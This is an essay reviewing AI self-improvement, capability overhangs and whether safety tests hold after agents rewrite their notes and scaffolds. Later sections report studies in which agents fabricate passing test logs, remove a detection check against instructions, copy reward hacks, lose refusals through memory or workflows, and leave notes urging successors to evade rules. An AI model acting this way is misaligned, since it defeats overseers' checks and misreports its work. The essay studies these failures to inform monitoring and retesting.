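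Staff estimates have risen too. In October, Anthropic employees using its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. That is more than the tenfold rise in the earlier calculation, but the newer model presumably also scores higher on the index, so the gain is divided across more points. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence.

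Alternatively, the loop could accelerate only for tasks that software can check. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration, because a model could become very good at optimising code while remaining poor at finding new research directions. Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 that is consistent with this view. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished human papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could set up the experiments but did badly at the research, persisting with approaches that were plainly not working. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that no publicly disclosed system sets its own research agenda.

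Forecasts vary widely, partly because they concern different events. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-author of Anthropic's report, gave a 60% chance that some AI system could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. Such full automation would bring acceleration only if r were high enough. Ege Erdil gave a 20% chance to a stronger claim, that an intelligence explosion would happen before 2029. Erdil also co-wrote a 2024 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite as evidence that software progress doesn't accelerate without AI feeding back into the research. In a 2025 survey, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts both chips and software, would triple by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

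### A measurement that could settle it

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their software is improving, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI, and how many technical advances come from AI. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting of this kind. These figures would narrow the range for r, but a controlled trial would test the loop more directly.

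A company could randomly give its research teams either its newest model or an older one, with the same computing budget for experiments, and compare how much each group improved training efficiency over three months. Models four points apart on the index would work better than models one point apart, because gains of 9% and 15% per point would compound to about 41% and 75%, which are much easier to tell apart. Because computing power would be limited, the result would include the effect of any bottleneck in experiments. The company would need to repeat the trial with several generations of models to see whether the gain per point was rising.

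The test could be far quicker for the three routes. Researchers could keep one model's weights fixed, let its scaffold improve itself for ten rounds, and track a measure with no top score. Burtsev proposes measuring the fall in the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, on a scale where every halving counts as an equal gain. Running ten rounds matters more than measuring any one round very precisely, because differences in ρ compound. With a ρ of 1.1 rather than 0.9, the gain is about a fifth larger in round two and about six times as large in round ten.

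## Would the gains arrive all at once?

A sudden gain could also come without an improvement loop, from an overhang of ability that a fixed model has but doesn't use. The size of the gain would depend on how much unused ability there is, and its speed on what has kept the model from using it.

### How much ability goes unused

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic estimate of how much more training computation would have brought the same gains as prompting, tools, scaffolds and cheap extra training. Matching most of these methods would have taken more than five times the training computation, and matching some would have taken more than twenty times.

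The computation used in the largest training runs was then growing roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals 1.2 years of progress and a twentyfold gain 2.2 years. Reaching AI Impacts' ten-year threshold would take a gain of about a millionfold. Different methods helped on different benchmarks, so their gains can't simply be multiplied together.

The gap is larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. The software developer Simon Willison notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's default scaffold, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own scaffold, at a cost of $19,000. OpenAI's scaffold keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next and compacts long histories, so the model can reuse earlier work. The gain came from memory, with no change to the weights. It was hardly a new discovery, though, because OpenAI presumably built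 the model to keep its reasoning, which the default scaffold discarded.

On software tasks, better scaffolds have mattered much less. In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code and Codex, the coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, with its own simpler scaffolds and found that neither did significantly better.

### A small model that could not stop thinking

In a November 2026 blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab at MIT described giving GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba, and letting it edit them by hand, without gradient descent. Astra changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The result is evidence of how much ability a model can hold without using it, although it came from changing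 the weights and not from any of the three routes.

The small model had a habit of reconsidering its answer over and over until it ran out of tokens. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, lists the MIT group's figures: 93% of answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens before the edit, and 33% afterwards. The edit itself was simple. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, worked out that it has this form:

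W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

W is a block of weights, and u is a vector of length one that marks a direction in the model's internal signals. The model writes more strongly along u when it is looping. The term uuᵀW is the part of W that writes in that direction. Subtracting it six times leaves −5 times that part, so the edit reverses W's contribution along u and makes it five times as strong.

Syed also ran the unedited model with its thinking mode switched off, and it scored 41.0%. Changing that one setting would therefore have given a user about four fifths of the well-known gain. Syed then used ordinary gradient descent to find another edit, which changed just 140 weights and scored 39.0% with a limit of only 4,096 tokens.

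Syed found a further gain by combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of a larger gradient edit. With both edits, the model scored 62.2%, 21 points above its score with thinking off. (Syed chose the best of three strengths using the test problems themselves, so the true figure may be slightly lower.) People using the model in either mode would not have guessed that it could score this high.

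A short prompt could hold as much information as the weight changes that released this ability, but there may be no prompt that has the same effect. Specifying which 140 weights to change and their new values takes about 5,600 bits. By the formula for how much information a prompt can carry, that fits in at most about 340 tokens.

Control code has a better chance of producing a sudden gain. Kundu asked Claude Opus 5.5 to repair the same model, and its score rose from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%, depending on how many practice runs Claude could use. Claude's edits all acted at the model's output, making its choice of tokens more random and changing how readily it wrote "Wait" or ended its reasoning. A scaffold could make adjustments like these while the model runs, without changing the weights. The added randomness alone, which most users can set with a single number, raised the score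 to about 21%.

### Do strong models hold as much?

Gains of this kind probably wouldn't arrive all at once. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 separate attempts by Astra to edit two sizes of Qwen3.5. On the small model, one edit of 1,023 weights raised the MATH-500 score by 29 points. On the version with 9 billion weights, the best gain on any of seven benchmarks was 3 points. Neither Astra nor Claude could much improve Gemma 3 270M, a tiny Google model that rarely loops.

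The larger model already solved 97.7% of MATH-500, so it had almost no room to improve on that test. But it answered only about 35% of a set of hard medical questions correctly, and Astra found no edit worth keeping there either. Astra left the original weights in place in six of the 16 attempts.

The size of the gain also depends on luck. Three searches on the small model, with the same benchmark and budget, gained 29, 5 and 27 points. Someone who ran only the second search might have concluded that there was little capability to release.

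Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, asked models to edit their own weights. The rules barred two easy repairs: changing the final output layers, and making the model stop thinking early regardless of the problem. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit by a model with 27 billion weights raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%. The smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. Each session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

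The best evidence of a large overhang in a bigger model concerns reasoning. Ward, Riechers and Shai took a model with 32 billion weights and no reasoning training, and made the simplest possible kind of adjustment to its weight tables. The adjusted model recovered 73% to 90% of the benchmark performance that full reasoning training produced. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation* reports that setting fewer than 0.05% of a model's weights to zero can match full training. If reasoning training mostly redirects abilities a model already has, the models of 2023 had a great deal of unused ability.

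That overhang came out in stages. The prompt "Let's think step by step" released part of it in 2022, longer prompts and search code released more, and reasoning training released much of the rest from 2024 on. Gradient descent also had to find the small adjustments in these experiments, and even a tiny change can be very hard to find from outside the network.

### How often other technologies jumped

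AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and found that 12 of them (32%) had at least one clear jump of more than a century's progress. Ten events caused these jumps. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so 32% is closer to an upper limit on the base rate than an estimate of it. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies and suggests that perhaps a third of those, or 8% of all 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

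The forecast this gives for AI depends on whether one counts jumps per year or per new record. The average trend had 0.001 large, clear jumps a year, which gives AI a 1% chance of one over the next decade. But 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, which gives a 25% chance of at least one over AI's next 20 records. The yearly rate seems too low for a field moving this fast, and the rate per record seems too high because successive AI records tend to be small steps a few weeks apart.

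The reasons for the jumps are more useful than the rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aircraft had improved steadily since 1903, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the necessary 1,600 miles. If the Wright brothers' first plane had been able to fly that far, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

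Long-range missiles are a purer case. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do it was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace points out that anyone watching the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted the jump. An agent's memory might similarly improve for years on short tasks, then suddenly become important once it lets the agent keep track of a month-long project.

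Other jumps came from new physics and a surge of money, as with nuclear weapons, or because someone decided to build something enormous. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it and lost money for years. Such jumps are common in single features of a product. The 16 trends that tracked single features averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. A score on one benchmark is a bit like a ship's weight, so a jump in it is weaker evidence than a jump in what agents can do across many kinds of work.

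In fourteen of the fifteen trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one of those changes coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster growth afterwards.

AI Impacts has also responded to the argument for sudden gains that a new system can spread to millions of copies at once, which applies well to prompts. It replies that nearly all software can spread this way, and that each new copy usually replaces one that was slightly worse. Fast copying can therefore spread a sudden gain widely, but something else has to cause the gain.

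### Steps and bends in AI's own record

In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed abilities that were absent in small language models but present in large ones, and called them "emergent". On some arithmetic tasks, for instance, models scored near zero until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply, a kind of jump that seemed hard to predict.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the scoring created most of these steps. A test that requires every digit of a sum to be right gives no credit for getting closer. When they scored the same answers by how many digits were wrong, the improvement was smooth. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing ways of scoring.

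The reply is convincing about prediction, but it doesn't show that the steps are unreal. A customer who needs a correct sum gains nothing from one that is nearly right. Du and colleagues (2024) also found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their training error fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. So some steps seem to remain even when the measure changes.

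Broad measures of AI capability show that progress has sped up at times, but they show no clear leap. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best score on its Capabilities Index had begun to rise nearly twice as fast, at about 15 points a year instead of 8. It dated the change to around April 2024, some months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so either the date is slightly off or reasoning models were only part of the cause.

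METR's time horizons show a similar pattern. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the horizon from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, a pace that brings as much progress in a year as the old one did in 23 months.

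Claude Opus 4.6 looked like a leap when it came out in February 2026, because its time horizon was twice that of the leading model two months earlier. Horizons doubled every seven months on the old trend, so the model was five months early. METR's uncertainty range for its horizon was 5 to 66 hours. The model would have been less than two years ahead of the trend even at 66 hours, and no advance at all at 5 hours.

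However, these measurements could miss a real jump. Ten years of progress at the old pace would turn a 12-hour horizon into one of more than 800 working years. In a January update, METR (2026) had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on only five of them. After a jump that large, METR would have seen the model solve every task, but could not have measured how far its abilities exceeded the test.

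Progress that feels abrupt can still be close to its trend. On 14 January, a METR researcher made forecasts for 2026. A month later, the researcher wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software engineering forecasts already seemed much too cautious.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, provides a more detailed record. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that training time fell from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 documented steps, a 33-fold speedup. The average step made training only about 4% faster, but someone who saw only the first and last results would have seen one large jump.

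### What would make a gradual gain look sudden

Secrecy is the simplest way the gains could arrive all at once. If a company's models doubled in ability every 3.6 months and it released nothing for a year, the public would see a tenfold rise on the day of the next release. This wouldn't count as a jump under AI Impacts' formula, but everyone outside the company would have to adjust to a year of change at once. Dated results from the unreleased models would show that progress had been smooth. Anthropic's internal data have already done this once, making it hard to argue that Mythos was a single step.

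Lifting a restriction can have the same effect. In Syed's tests, the small Qwen model with Astra's edit scored 6.7% under a limit of 4,096 tokens, 27.5% with 16,000 and 52.1% with about 32,000. A developer who had only allowed short answers would think the edit was useless, then see a sudden gain of 45 points after raising the limit to 32,000. This case is easy to recognise because the gain disappears when the limit is restored.

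Reliability can hide progress for longer, since a small rise in accuracy per step can turn almost certain failure on a long task into frequent success. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* points out that time horizons are shorter if a model has to succeed 80% of the time, but still grow exponentially, so a stricter standard mainly delays the date at which a system becomes useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* disputes that benchmark results carry over to real work at all. It argues that the length of real tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts had implied. If so, models may be improving on benchmarks while something messier holds them back at work. If error rates for single steps fall smoothly while the number of completed projects shoots up, the jump is like the missile's, and people could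 have forecast it.

An agent might also find an improvement before its developers do. Agents that keep notes and rewrite their prompts can pass a better method to other copies within minutes, while developers may not read those notes for weeks. The newsletter Last Week in AI reports that OpenAI's internal agents coordinated on the open internet for over a month without the company's knowledge. To establish that agents found a method first, investigators would need dated copies of every note and prompt to compare with the earliest description by an employee. Without those records, a gain that the agents had built up over weeks would look like a sudden breakthrough when someone noticed it.

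Developers could distinguish several of these cases fairly cheaply by keeping a few old models and old scaffolds and running every model in every scaffold each month, at the same cost per task. If scores suddenly rose and the old models improved just as much in the new scaffold, the ability was already in their weights and the scaffold made it usable. If only the newest model improved, and did so in every scaffold, the cause would be its training. A gain that needed both the new model and the new scaffold would be the hardest to foresee, because testing either one with older parts would not have shown it.

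## Do earlier safety training and tests still hold afterwards?

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and follow rules, changes only the weights, θ. Testers then evaluate those weights with one scaffold, Σ₁. Once an agent has rewritten its notes, prompts and search code, the same weights run with a different scaffold, Σₜ, and nobody has tested that combination.

If a laboratory gives an agent 1,000 independent test tasks and sees no violations, it can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 0.3%, but only for that version of the agent and on similar tasks. Once the agent has new notes, the rate could be the same or a hundred times higher, and the old results don't show which. Tests of dangerous abilities have a similar weakness, since an agent that couldn't do something harmful in March may be able to do it in June with a better scaffold.

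The extreme version of this worry is Claim 2 of the sharp left turn, that alignment techniques stop working as abilities rise sharply. The experiments so far test a milder question, whether ordinary changes to a scaffold can weaken good behaviour, and involve no such leap in ability.

### Notes and workflows that weaken refusals

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B extracted strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repair. In another, a search program spent 20 rounds looking for the best way to organise calls to a smaller Qwen model on programming exercises. Shao and colleagues then asked both agents for harmful code. They also tried a cautionary instruction, such as telling the agent to treat its memories as references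 only.

| | Before | After | After, with a cautionary instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Notes: harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The workflow result has a simple explanation. The winning workflow wrote three solutions independently and then had the model combine them into one answer, which tended to favour the most detailed. If the model refuses with probability q, and the last step prefers any solution to a refusal, the system refuses only when all three attempts do:

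q³ = 0.363³ ≈ 0.048

That is 4.8%, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. Repeated attempts make a rare lapse likely, just as they make a rare success likely. More search can therefore undo fairly strong safety training unless the step that picks the answer also checks for harm.

The effect of the notes is harder to explain. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience. Any long block of coding advice in the prompt might also cause some of the drop.

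An agent can also learn bad shortcuts from its memory. Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models of 2025 a set of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of which actions had earned good feedback. When given 40 new requests, the models made a harmful choice 71.8% of the time on average, repeating an action that had worked before but now harmed the user or the business. They never did this without the memories. In one case, the agent told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The researchers wrote these memories by hand, so the figures don't measure how often agents would pick up such habits by themselves.

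In a longer simulation, a customer service agent built up its own memory over 100 rounds, with a safety check every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. When models instead retrained their own weights, their safety declined gradually. The memory agent's sudden rise in bad behaviour is the nearest thing in these experiments to a sudden jump, although its timing is rough because each check used only ten test questions.

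Tools that an agent builds can also create risks when it reuses them. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could build a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it in a second task where security mattered. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, sometimes because the tool was flawed and sometimes because the agent skipped a check when it reused a sound one.

### An agent that disabled its own check

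When the Darwin Gödel Machine's context grew very long, the model sometimes made up a tool call and its results. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes one agent that wrote a log of passing tests that had never run, and later relied on that log as proof that its changes worked.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe how they tried to stop the imaginary tool calls by running the system for 150 rounds with that as its new goal. Their software put markers in the record whenever a real tool ran. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call without making one. The 96th agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by making real improvements. The 114th scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent, because it had removed the markers, against explicit instructions. The check could then no longer detect the imitation,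 which continued.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and saw more gaming when they left it visible. The edit looks like routine tidying, since it replaced text markers with a more structured log. A search that keeps whatever scores best will keep such an edit whether or not the agent meant to cheat.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, all with fixed weights. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The rules forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified.

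Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could read a file of their teammates' submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a dishonest submission that had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose file contained only honest work.

A single sentence in the instructions could greatly increase cheating, even without an example to copy. When lone agents were told that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 cheated with an empty team file and no such sentence. The sentence was true and didn't mention cheating, so an agent revising its own prompt could easily add something like it.

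An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may learn from the record how to cheat, as well as that cheating is allowed. A warning from an honest agent in the team chat worked much better if it came before the system had accepted a cheat. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled and 82% if it was labelled as accepted.

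Cheating spread strongly through examples of working code, but there is little evidence here that it spreads through an agent's own notes on what it did. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

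The results also depended on the model. In 84 trials, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat that had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. This suggests that some safety training can hold up under this pressure. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all used programming problems that an honest agent could not pass.

### What reading, testing and reverting can do

The best reply to these concerns is that people can inspect a scaffold. A developer can read a note, delete one line of a prompt, or compare two versions of a program. Developers can also test weights and roll them back, but they can't read them or easily remove one lesson while keeping the rest.

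This has already worked. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept a record of every change, and its designers used that record to catch the missing markers. In July 2026, Reuters reported that an OpenAI agent had left notes apparently intended for future versions of itself. In September, OpenAI disclosed related cases in which models in training tried to steer their successors through handover summaries. Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia rejtélyes üzeneteket hagyott az utódainak* (2026) reports that a monitoring system alerted researchers, that a search of the training data then found 27 summaries in which a model urged the next one to get around its rules, and that OpenAI says it has fixed the problem.

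Testing a new scaffold before use can also take little effort. Ten harmful requests would almost certainly have exposed the change in the coding agent, because with its new notes it would refuse all ten only about 0.2% of the time. Rare failures take far more tests to find. If an agent misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once.

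Agents can write more code than people have time to read. The Minecraft agents wrote 2,783 programs in 27 hours, and a person who spent two minutes on each would need 93 hours. Another AI system could read them, but it may miss the same things. Some self-written code is also hard to interpret, as with AIDE².

Even a clear note can have effects that are hard to foresee. A reviewer would probably approve the note "The customer gave a high rating after a refund" because it is accurate and looks harmless. They would probably also approve a workflow that writes three answers and combines them, which looks just as harmless. Testing the whole agent is therefore a better safeguard than reading its parts, as long as the agent can't alter the test.

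Reverting a change doesn't undo its effects elsewhere. When the team file included a notice that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that posted a result publicly despite instructions to share it only internally. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen and used the result.

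### How safety frameworks allow for later gains

Laboratories' safety frameworks account for later gains in capability by testing models at full strength, leaving a margin below dangerous levels, and retesting. All three measures help, but they were designed mainly for new models.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 policy for judging severe risks, treats any one-time attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound, as quoted in ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. That is the right starting point for an agent that may improve later. Yet when OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it described capability tests at maximum reasoning effort as a way to get an upper bound. More reasoning lengthens the working text for one task, but it doesn't supply a month of notes or a better search program. GPT-6 Astra's large gain on ARC-AGI-3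 from a change of scaffold shows that such a bound could be far too low.

The safety tests for the same update, which covered matters such as disallowed content, used the lowest reasoning settings because most use happens at those settings. OpenAI can learn little from them about an agent several weeks into a project. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version of the framework.

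A safety margin is only as reliable as the capability measurement it is based on. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that interval covers almost three years of progress. METR did not consider the estimate robust, partly because it had to discard attempts in which the model cheated, which left no data for several long tasks. METR used other evidence to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals, but the time horizon estimate was too uncertain to set a precise safety margin.

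The value of retesting depends on when it happens. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, provides for regular Risk Reports and external review. Version 3.0, from February, set the interval between reports at three to six months. At the pace of AIDE²'s eight-day run, a scaffold could accept 80 to 160 rewrites in that time, though the pace would probably slow as improvements became harder to find. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the policy's basic design principle. That flexibility lets Anthropic respond early to a surprising gain, but it also leaves the decision to do so largely to Anthropic.

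The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines all three approaches. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers should do a full risk assessment just before releasing a model and run lighter tests throughout its life, including after release. The full assessment must include a safety margin that allows for gaps in earlier tests, and developers must assess the risks again before they update their report on the model. The code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's enforcement powers begin on August 2, 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

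Developers know to test again when they have a new model, but there is no clear time to retest an agent that edits its notes every hour. If the agent runs on a customer's computers, the model's developer may never see the notes. The customer can see them but may lack the tests and expertise to judge whether the agent is still safe.

Short tests also miss behaviour that takes time to develop, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out. When the OpenAI model that posted its result publicly worked for long periods, it failed in several ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions and can stop the sequence. This was a new model rather than an old one with a new scaffold, but the same remedy would suit both.

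Developers could also let an agent work through several hundred realistic tasks, freeze its notes, prompts and code, and then run the full set of safety tests on the result. They would repeat this at intervals with the scaffolds that customers use. One early test is not enough. The customer service agent, for example, would have passed at round 50 and failed at round 60.
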